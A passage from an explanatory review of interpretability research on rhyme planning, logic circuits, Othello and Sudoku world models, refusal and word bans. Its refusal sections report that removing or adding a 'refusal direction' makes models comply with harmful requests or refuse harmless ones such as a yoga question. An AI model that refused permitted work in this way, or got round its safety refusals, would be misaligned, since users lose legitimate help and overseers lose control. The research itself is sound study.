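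The paper also suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to retain a rhyme once it has found one. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and rhymed unreliably, while Gemma 2 2B has 26. The two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish this. Depth alone is clearly not enough for a plan at the newline, since patching the newline had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B, which has 64 layers, or in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80.

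### Where the studies really disagree

Part of the dispute is about terminology, since all three papers describe a model that gets its rhyme from the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues call it forward planning when a change at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, as do Hanna and Ameisen. Ma and Rui find much the same effect at the last word but say that the model *conditions on* the first line's rhyming word.

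Ma and Rui's usage seems better for this case, because the sound of "brick" is already in the text and a model can use it without having chosen a future word. By that standard, steering the last word is not by itself evidence of planning, and the claim that even models with 1 billion parameters plan depends mainly on the regeneration test.

Differences between the models account for another part. Newline steering works in Gemma 2 9B, but Jacopin found nothing at the newline in Gemma 2 2B, and Ma and Rui found nothing in Gemma 3 12B. These results are compatible because they come from different models. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model has the effect, since one with 9 billion parameters has it and one with 70 billion doesn't. Nobody has shown whether the cause is training data, architecture or something else.

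The papers still disagree about backward planning, but less than their conclusions suggest. In Gemma 2 9B, the rhyme can influence a word three places before the end of the line. Qwen3 retrieves the rhyme sound around the middle of the line or later, and the sound has at most a weak effect on the words between that point and the rhyme. Neither result shows a model choosing "rabbit" at the newline and building the line around it. Gemma 3 27B is the best candidate for that among the open models, but experiments on it haven't yet tested whether a particular planned word affects the words leading up to it.

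| Study | Models | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | The end of the first line controls the rhyme in all of them, and the second line favours its rhyme more than chance. The newline has a strong effect in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. | How early the preparation starts, and how much of it is due to shared topics |
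| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Larger models fetch the sound near the end of the line. Steering reaches a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the altered line hardly helps. | Whether the few features for particular words are the start of real planning |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, 0.6 to 70 billion | Larger models encode the rhyme at the newline, but only Gemma 3 27B clearly uses it there. | Whether the newline holds a word or a sound, and whether it shapes the words before the rhyme |
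| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Injected features can change the rhyme at the token right before it, in a small share of cases. The newline has no effect. | Whether the same method would find a newline plan in larger open models |

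## Applying stated rules in logic problems and board games

None of the prompts in the rhyme experiments defined rhyme, and many different lines would have satisfied the constraint. Logic problems are stricter because the prompt gives a rule and some facts, and the conclusion has to follow from them. A model might literally use logic to solve them, by finding the relevant rule, checking the facts and drawing the conclusion.

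Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, looked for these steps in the pretrained models Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. In one of their problems, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the model must give the truth value of C. The prompt includes four or six solved examples to show the model how to answer. The correct answer here would be "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." The letters vary at random between problems, so memorised answers wouldn't help.

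The researchers studied the model just before it writes the first letter, "A". To choose this letter, the model has to pick the rule that ends in C, ignore D, and determine that A is true and B is not. Choosing the first letter seems to be the difficult part, because the models always started with the wrong letter when they got an "or" question wrong.

### From the question to the answer

In Gemma 2 9B, the team identified 13 important attention heads, which fall into four families. The percentages below exclude attention to the solved examples.

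- *Rule-locating heads* work at the "C" in the question. The clearest one puts over 85% of its attention on the "C" at the end of "A or B implies C", and so brings information about that rule to the question.
- *Mover heads* work at the colon after "Answer", where the model is about to write. The main one puts about half of its attention on the "C" in the question and copies what the rule-locating heads stored there.
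- *Fact-processing heads* also work at the colon. One puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence with the relevant fact, "A is true".
- *Decision heads* attend to the letter the model should write. When the model is right, one of them puts about 80% of its attention on "A".

Attention patterns don't show that the model needs these heads, so the researchers used patching. They changed the question from C to E, which makes "D" the correct first letter, and copied one head's activation from the E run into the C run. The effect, defined as for the two rhyme heads in Gemma 2 9B, is the share of the full change in the score difference between "D" and "A" that the patch reproduces. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete switch. Except for the first, the feed-forward layers mostly had effects below 0.1.

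Patching individual parts of the heads showed that, for most of the important ones, the effect came from the query vector, which determines where a head attends. For the mover heads, the effect came from the content they copy. This fits their proposed role, since they read from the same place whatever the question is.

Another experiment swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. The team then copied only the rules' keys, the vectors that queries match against, from the swapped prompt into the original. This should make a head that locates the right rule attend to the wrong place. The model's preference for the right answer fell, and the keys with the largest effects belonged mainly to rule-locating heads.

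The researchers also made A false and B true. In Mistral, copying keys from the changed facts had an effect of 0.34 through the fact-processing heads, but little effect through the decision heads. Changing the query of a decision head at the colon had an effect of 0.28. This suggests that decision heads depend on what earlier heads have collected and don't read the truth values directly.

### Are these heads enough?

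The team ran the original question with the other attention heads frozen at their activations from the alternative question. A value of 1 means the model's output favors the correct letter as strongly as usual, and −1 means it favors the other letter just as strongly.

| Heads free to respond to the real question | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
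| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Removing any one family of heads eliminates most of the effect, so the model doesn't seem to have a spare copy of any step. However, the feed-forward layers could still change throughout the test. The test also measures only the effect of changing the question, and doesn't explain how earlier layers prepare the rules and facts that these heads use.

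The three models contain the same four families of attention heads, with similar attention patterns. Hong and colleagues call the circuits analogous, not identical, and note that nobody has a rigorous way to measure how similar two such circuits are. In Gemma 2 27B, some fact-processing heads influence the output directly instead of through the decision heads. The team studied this model less thoroughly because of the compute required.

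Similar behaviour can come from a different mechanism. The researchers trained a three-layer model only on these problems, and it reached 100% accuracy. The circuit in the pretrained models does most of its computation after the question appears and in fairly separate steps, while the small model mixes the steps. For a simple rule like "D implies E", a probe can already read the small model's answer after the second layer.

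### What the word "or" contributes

The circuits in the two smaller models are weaker evidence of logic than they may seem, because the team examined these models only on rules with "or". Given the rule "A or B implies C", if A is true and B is false, the correct first letter is A. The heads could find it by choosing a true letter from those before "implies C", without using the word "or".

Rules with "and" can separate these possibilities. With the same facts, the answer to "A and B implies C" should begin with "B", since one false premise is enough to leave C undetermined. Hong and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B on both kinds of problem and report 86% accuracy in their main text, though they call it nearly perfect in an appendix. They found two heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule. When they patched these heads with activations from a version of the problem that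 used the other word, the model's choice between A and B shifted strongly. So the logical word itself affects which fact this model selects.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 kinds of logical rule in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two Qwen3 models. In one problem, A is true, B is false and C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model has to say whether C is true. The model has to negate B's value and combine the result with "not A", so the relevant fact, that B is false, is not itself the answer. Some problems also required an intermediate conclusion.

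Chen and colleagues replaced the activations for each part of the prompt with averages, one layer at a time. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order was the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt, so it doesn't just follow the order of the text. They also found heads in middle and late layers that attend again to the truth values. Removing these heads from Qwen3 reduced accuracy far more than removing randomly chosen heads with no identified role. In Mistral, random removal also did serious damage, and in Llama the effects of removal did not distinguish the different kinds of head.

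The two problems in each pair differed by one fact, and the analysis used only pairs in which the model answered both correctly. When the facts came first, Qwen3 answered both correctly in about 75% of pairs, Llama in 38% and Mistral in 35%. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so many of Llama's and Mistral's successes may be luck.

This work extends the evidence to more rules and models, but it still doesn't show how the models carry out logical operations, which is a central step. Chen and colleagues show when the feed-forward layers matter, but not whether these layers compute the negation or the "or". The Gemma and Mistral circuits could almost skip this computation because their first answer token was a letter already in the prompt.

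### Learning the rules of Othello from moves

Researchers had earlier looked for learned rules in networks trained on a single game. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on Othello, in which each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The model received only lists of moves such as "A4", with no board and no rules, and had to predict a legal next move.

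After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers then trained another model on data with no games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate on ordinary test games was 0.02%, so it can't have been repeating memorised games.

Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations. The best probe, a small neural network, had an error rate of 1.7%, while linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes did poorly because the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc therefore switches between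 "mine" and "yours" every turn, even if it keeps its colour. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

Both teams also changed the model's internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added a vector that switched one disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the vector, the predictions had an average of 2.72 errors on the altered board, counting both illegal moves the model predicted and legal moves it missed. With the vector, the average fell to 0.10. The model therefore uses its board representation to predict legal moves.

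But Nanda and colleagues found that this is only part of the mechanism. From about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. This became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. The model may then use shortcuts that don't need the whole board. It still uses its internal board too, since changing that board late in the game worked almost as well, with 0.112 errors. A later paper, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), cites an analysis by jylin04 and colleagues as showing that the Othello model's picture of the game is fragmented.

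### A constraint checker for Sudoku

Sudoku's rules allow each digit only once in every row, column and 3×3 box. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of a program that solves these puzzles. The transformer completed 97.5% of new grids correctly.

Probes for whether a given digit is already present in a given row, column or box were perfectly accurate in the network's middle layers, while linear probes for the digit in each cell were right only about 80% of the time. Knowing which digits are already present is exactly what is needed to rule digits out. If a cell's row contains 1, 2 and 3, its column 4, 5 and 6, and its box 7 and 8, only 9 is left.

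Some attention heads in the middle layers specialise in particular rows, columns or boxes. They lower the scores of digits already there and raise the scores of missing ones. When the team removed the variation in the output of three such heads, the scores of illegal digits rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in each head's own region and fell slightly in a comparable region. The comparison with another region makes this result more convincing than the team's main patching experiment, which changed the network's top prediction almost every time, even in early layers where the representation had not yet formed.

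The last layer contains 91 neurons that detect when a cell has only one possible digit left. Each raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by about 3. This works because the correct digit already has the highest score of the nine in 98.77% of cases, so the increase makes the network fill in that cell now. When the researchers disabled the neurons for one cell, the probability of the correct digit there fell by 0.59, while another cell with only one possible digit was barely affected.

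These heads and neurons literally check constraints. However, the network was trained only on Sudoku, with examples from a program that applies the same deductions. This result shows that next-token training can produce a constraint checker, but not that a general language model contains one.

### Many narrow rules instead of one

Each of the 91 neurons is a detector for a single cell. Every one of the 81 cells has its own detector, and ten have a second. The network hasn't learned one operation, "fill in a cell with one possibility", that it applies anywhere on the board, but because the detectors cover every cell, the result is hard to distinguish from a general rule.

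Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", each of which recognises a limited property of a problem and promotes answers that fit. One neuron they list promotes tokens such as "5", "05" and "005". They classify it under two heuristics, one for results with the digit pattern 005 and one for results from 4 to 6. Neither property identifies the answer by itself, but several heuristics together can produce the right one.

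In an invented example of how this can work and where it fails, a model applies two heuristics to the logic problems. One adds 2 to the score of every letter that comes before "implies C", and the other adds 2 to the score of every letter marked true. D is true in every problem.

| Rule | Facts | Right first letter | Score of A | Score of B | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B implies C | A true, B false | A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
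| A or B implies C | A false, B true | B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A and B implies C | A true, B false | B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A or B implies C | A false, B false | A | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The heuristics work for any letters, so this model would do well on new problems that resemble the top two rows. It gives the wrong answer for "and" because neither heuristic uses that word. When A and B are both false, even the irrelevant D gets the same score as the right answer. Training only on problems like those in the top two rows would never reveal the mistake, because the heuristics answer all of those correctly.

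A rule therefore differs from a set of heuristics partly in which cases it covers. Researchers can see from a circuit diagram that a model takes several sensible steps, but they need to test the model on unusual inputs to find out whether those steps cover every case the rule does.

### Good predictions from an incoherent model

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed stricter tests for tasks with a definite set of states and rules for moving between them. The tests draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, in which two sequences count as leading to the same state exactly when they allow all the same continuations. In Othello, players can sometimes reach the same position by making moves in a different order. A model that understands the position should allow the same future moves whichever order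 it saw. It should also be able to distinguish positions that allow different future moves.

Checking only whether the next move is legal can miss both kinds of failure. If a model confuses two positions that have the same legal moves now but different ones three turns later, its immediate predictions are all correct even though its representation of the game is wrong.

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to games, logic puzzles and navigation. The models did well on existing measures, but the new tests showed that their world models were much less coherent than those measures suggested. Such models could also fail on slightly different tasks. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so researchers running tests like these need a cutoff for which continuations count as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* proposes a method that avoids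 such sensitive cutoffs.

The successful Othello interventions don't contradict these findings. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. If f turns a board s into the model's internal version of it, then for every legal move m

f(the board after m) = the internal update of f(s) by m

The model gives the right moves after one disc is changed, which shows that it uses f(s). This doesn't show that the equation holds in every position, and the late-game shortcuts are a reason to doubt that the model always relies on f(s) alone.

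Pretrained models can also be less accurate on one version of a problem than on an equivalent one. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B each logic problem in two versions that differed only in whether the facts or the expression came first. The model's accuracy was 87.0% with the facts first and 74.2% with the expression first. It processed the facts, the expression and the question in the same order across its layers in both versions, so a stable sequence of internal steps was not enough to make it apply the rules equally well.

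## Declining to answer

The rules of the logic problems were in the prompt. Chat models also follow restrictions that no prompt mentions, because their developers trained them to decline certain requests. Researchers have closely studied two of these restrictions, one against inventing facts about people the model has no information about and the other against helping with harmful requests. A model can satisfy either restriction by declining, and the choice between declining and answering often comes at the first word of the response.

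### Why a model declines to guess

Without chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". No known athlete has that name, but a sentence like this nearly always continues with a sport, so the guess is reasonable next-token prediction. When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it has no definite record of such a person. Pre-training rewards the guess, so declining must come from the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

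Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology with an attribution graph, as they did for the carrot couplet. Features related to sports push Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. These features are normally active when an assistant corrects the premise of a question or says it lacks information. Unexpectedly, their main input comes from features that respond to almost any chat-formatted prompt. Declining therefore seems to be the default in a chat, and something has to switch it off before Haiku answers.

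Features for unfamiliar names add to this default. The separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" activate them, as does a generic feature for first names, so they also seem to be active whenever a name appears. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

The team tested this account by changing the activity of the model's features. When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes responded with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be very strong compared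 with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### When a name is only half familiar

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson, and activating them made Haiku invent a paper. Several of these features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and substantially suppressing them made Haiku decline.

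A simplified version of the circuit, with invented numbers, shows how this error comes about. Let u be the activity of the unfamiliar-name features and k the activity of the known-entity and known-answer features. Any chat prompt contributes 2 to the "can't answer" features, so their activity is

c = max(0, 2 + u − k)

and the model declines if c is above 1.

| Question | u | k | c | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
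| Batkin's sport | 1 | 0 | 3 | Declines |
| Jordan's sport | 0 | 4 | 0 | Correct answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Wrong answer |
| The same, with known-entity and known-answer features suppressed | 1 | 0 | 3 | Declines |

The formula has no term for whether the model can recall the fact it needs. A familiar name is usually a good sign that it can, but Haiku recognises Karpathy's name and still can't name one of his papers. Once the default of declining is off, the model gives the most plausible answer it can, which in this case is a deep-learning paper because Karpathy is a deep-learning researcher.

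### Known and unknown names in open models

The Haiku account relies on a handful of questions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide broader, independent evidence. They studied the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated the main experiments in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

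They then searched for features with sparse autoencoders, relatives of the transcoder that describe the activations at one point in the network as a short list of active features. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names, and scored it by the type of name on which it did worst:

score = the minimum over the four types of (share of known names − share of unknown names)

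A feature's score is its lowest separation across all types, so one that separates players by 0.85 but songs by only 0.2 scores 0.2. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers. One of them responds to "12 Angry Men", and another responds to the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". The team also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name features were active more often on these titles and the known-name features less often.

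Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost all of 100 questions, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model greatly reduced such refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced them slightly and led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Effects in the other two models were similar but weaker. As with the rhyme features, these results don't measure how much the models normally rely on the features, because the steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations they were added to.

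Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base version of Gemma, before any chat training, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. So pre-training seems to teach the model to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, which helps it predict text, and chat training seems to connect this distinction to declining to answer.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma, certain attention heads copy facts from the name to the end of the question, and they attend more to known names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was famous. The Haiku graphs could not have shown this effect because they hold attention fixed.

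### From particular harms to a general refusal

Refusing harmful requests requires a different kind of detector. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku declined, since mixing them produces a toxic gas, but it would advertise either one separately. Neither word alone triggers the refusal, so the model has to infer the danger from the combination.

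To see how such refusals work beyond a single prompt, the team used the transcoder's estimates of how features influence one another on average. They started from a feature that responds to harmful requests in general and traced its inputs and outputs. Its inputs include many features for particular harms, such as backdoors in computer systems. These features also respond in ordinary documents that contain no request. The general feature responds mostly in chats, when a user requests something harmful or inappropriate. It activates refusal features in later layers, and these lead to words such as "I apologize".

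Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about separate harms in pre-training, and that finetuning then connects them to a general feature and to refusal. Their evidence is that dictionaries of features built only from pre-training text contained very few refusal features. This is weak support, because such text contains few refusals, so a dictionary built from it could miss refusal features even if the model had them. However, Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests, which suggests that finetuning partly strengthens an existing tendency.

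### One direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler description in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector to the models' activations made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Weakening the activations along the vector's direction made models refuse harmful requests less often, but Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found that many refusals for other reasons remained.

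Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, didn't compute a direction from averages but searched for directions by their effect on refusals. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they found whole regions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone consists of all the mixtures

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions and none of the weights λ is negative. Mixtures from these cones controlled refusal in up to five dimensions, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

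A cone of directions that promote refusal doesn't by itself prove that the model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a later layer triggers refusal based on how far the activation extends along one direction, w. Adding a vector of length α at an angle θ to w moves the activation by α cos θ along w, so every vector at less than 90 degrees to w would promote refusal, including many that are perpendicular to each other, even though the model uses only w.

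Perpendicular directions can still influence each other later in the network, so Wollschläger and colleagues also tested for independence. For example, if the activation contains two numbers, a and b, and the next layer adds a to b, then changing a in one layer changes b in the next. They found this kind of interaction between perpendicular refusal directions. They then searched for directions that leave one another's strength unchanged in every layer, and found several that still affected refusal. Acting on several of them together had a larger effect than acting on one, which is hard to explain if they all feed a single mechanism. But each additional direction was less effective, and the search optimised all of them towards the same example responses, so it is unclear how different the mechanisms are.

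The Haiku results also suggest that refusal is more complicated than a single direction. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly influenced the refusals, and these features fell into several loose groups.

### Recognising harm and declining

A more important problem is that the original direction could represent harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or both. It is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless instructions, and the models refuse nearly all of the harmful ones and accept nearly all of the harmless ones. The yoga response doesn't settle the question, because the added vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may only have made the model refuse, and the model then wrote the kind of reason that usually follows a refusal.

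In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. A model might, for example, refuse to explain how to kill the lights in a room. They examined activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for these requests mostly resembled those for other requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless. By the end of the formatting between the request and the response, they resembled those for other requests that the model likewise accepted or refused.

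This gave the researchers two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Adding either could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, refusal rates reached up to 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

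To distinguish the effects of the two directions, Zhao and colleagues presented a harmless request and asked the model whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so that recognising harm required the agreeable answer. Adding the harmfulness direction moved the models from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The first result is the stronger evidence, because a vector that merely promoted refusals would have moved them towards "No". The second is harder to interpret, because the refusal direction may leave the judgement of harm unchanged, or it may change the judgement but promote the word "No" enough to outweigh that change.

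The distinction matters because a model can break a restriction either by failing to represent that a request is harmful or by representing this and answering anyway. More examples of harmful requests might help with the first failure but do little for the second. A model can also refuse a request that it represents as harmless. For harmless requests that the models refused, the harmfulness measure was correct in 100% of cases in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen2. For harmful requests that the models accepted, it was correct in 93.9% of cases in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. So the claim that a model recognises the harm and complies anyway has good support in Llama 2 but little in the other two models.

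A model can also answer a question when it lacks the knowledge to do so, despite an internal sign of uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that a Gemma chat model had answered, some correctly and some incorrectly. One feature, which is active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown facts, tended to be more active before the wrong answers. It separated wrong from right answers with an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance.

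### How much the two restrictions share

Models also decline for other reasons, such as when a request is incomplete or requires an ability they don't have. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing information or abilities.

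Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. At the reported strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of requests in every case, and it refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma stress that it isn't human. Refusal rates this close to 100% could hide differences between the directions, but the pattern was broadly similar at lower strengths.

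Different directions may have the same effect because a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to w needs only twice the strength to move the activation equally far along w. Joad and colleagues found a set of features that many kinds of refusal share, along with others specific to one subject or style. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two restrictions directly, using matched prompts, and also describes a shared commitment to refuse, which then takes a form specific to the type of refusal. The comparison covers only single exchanges in a small controlled set.

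The detectors themselves are less likely to be shared. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) distinguishes whether a model knows enough to answer from whether it should refuse a harmful request. A model may know a lot about a dangerous subject and nothing about a harmless stranger.

The evidence is good on the first two of the four questions. Models encode whether a name is unfamiliar and whether a request is harmful, and changing these representations changes whether the models decline, though often only when the intervention is strong. The mechanisms also hold across many inputs, including the names of songs and cities and requests about hacking and dangerous chemicals. They fail in understandable ways when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact, or when a harmless request sounds alarming.

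The answer to the fourth question is a limited yes. Several restrictions seem to use a common gate between answering and declining, which makes this mechanism broader than the one for line width. But the gate controls only whether the model answers. A model asked to describe the sea without the word "water" has to answer and keep the word out of every sentence, and none of these experiments tested whether the features behind refusal help it do that.

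## Avoiding a forbidden word

A ban on a word usually has to name the word. "Do not use the word 'Paris'" puts "Paris" into the prompt, which can work against the ban because a word that has already appeared in a text often becomes more likely to appear again. To follow the instruction, the model has to identify the banned word from the prompt and lower its score. Suppose the mention adds 1 to the score of "Paris" and the ban subtracts 3, so the instruction lowers the score by 2. If the ban subtracted only 0.5, the instruction would raise the score by 0.5, and not mentioning the word would have worked better.

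People have a similar problem, since trying to suppress a thought can make it more persistent. Psychologists call this the white bear effect, after a 1987 study in which people tried not to think of a white bear. In language models, researchers can measure both the probability of the banned word and the trace it leaves in the activations.

### How strongly the context suggests the word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied word bans in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from 2024. Each of the 2,500 prompts contains a sentence with a gap that has one natural answer, such as "The largest planet in our solar system is ___" or "You use scissors to ___ paper". The prompt tells the model to fill the gap with a single word but forbids the natural one. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in total.

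The first version of the paper had errors in how it computed probabilities and replaced activations, among other things. Rana corrected the code and reran every experiment. The revised version keeps the basic finding about when bans fail but withdraws the main explanation of why they fail.

The basic finding uses a quantity that Rana calls *semantic pressure*, or P₀. This is the probability that the model would give the word if nothing forbade it. A word can have several spellings, such as "cut", "Cut" and "CUT", and "cut" can also be the start of "cutting". The definition therefore adds up all the spellings and counts each only if the word ends there:

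P₀ = Σₛ p(s) × p(the word ends after s)

If "cut" had a probability of 0.7 and the word ended there 90% of the time, and "Cut" had a probability of 0.2 and always ended there, P₀ would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.83. The first version counted some spellings twice and capped totals at 1.

Rana then fitted a rule for how often the model breaks the ban:

violation probability = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At P₀ = 0.1 the sum in brackets is −2.67, which gives a violation probability of about 6%. At P₀ = 0.9 it is −0.47, which gives about 39%. The observed rates are close to the rule, though not identical:

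| P₀ | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban | Fitted rule at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

A ban on a word fails more often when the context strongly suggests that word, but it works more than half the time even when the model would otherwise produce the word at least 80% of the time.

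The rule holds on average, but individual prompts vary widely. One possible reason is that P₀ measures how much the model favours the word, but not whether there is a good alternative. "Trim" or "snip" could replace "cut" in the scissors sentence, but the prompt about the largest planet has no correct substitute for "Jupiter". The two prompts could have the same P₀ and still differ greatly in how hard the ban is to obey.

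### All or nothing

Suppression is P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the word's probability without the ban and P₁ is its probability with the ban. Rana compared 1,876 successes with 624 failures, which are the prompts where the model's preferred answer is still the banned word. Among prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures.

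Because P₀ can't exceed 1, a drop of 0.90 leaves the word with a probability of at most 0.10 on average. In failures, it keeps at least 0.61. The ban nearly eliminates the word on some prompts and has little effect on others, which also explains much of the variation around the fitted rule. A predicted violation rate of 39% doesn't mean that the model has a 39% chance of failing on each prompt.

Part of this gap follows from how Rana defines failure, as the paper acknowledges. The banned word can be the model's preferred answer only if its probability is still high. If P₀ is 0.95 and a failure leaves the word at 0.5 or more, suppression can't exceed 0.45, whatever happens inside the model. But the definition doesn't explain why suppression is nearly complete in successes, since lowering the word's probability to 0.4 would often be enough to make the model prefer another answer.

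### Late layers for and against the word

Rana used the *logit lens* to find where the word emerges. This method converts the activation after each layer into token probabilities, as if it were the final layer's output. The word becomes likely only in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28, and successes and failures also diverge in these layers.

Rana then measured what each component contributes to the word's final score. If a component adds the vector c to the residual stream, its contribution to the score of word X is

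w_X · (γ ⊙ c / r)

where r is the overall size of the final vector, γ is a list of learned weights that rescales its entries one by one, and w_X is the vector the model uses to score X. For words of several tokens, Rana scored only the first.

In these late layers, the feed-forward layers raise the banned word's score and attention comes to lower it. At layer 27, on prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the feed-forward layer adds 9.7 to the score in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention subtracts 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Without the ban, these contributions are nearly the same in both groups, so the differences must come from how the model responds to the ban.

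Most of the gap in scores at this layer therefore comes from the feed-forward network. But only attention can bring information about the ban to this position, so it may matter more than its small direct contribution suggests. The figures also cover only the banned word's raw score. Softmax depends on differences between scores, so if rival words had a similar gap, some of the banned word's gap would not affect the output.

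In the first version, attention seemed to suppress the forbidden word more strongly in failures, but to be outweighed by an even stronger feed-forward layer. The corrected data in the revised version show that attention suppresses the word less strongly in failures.

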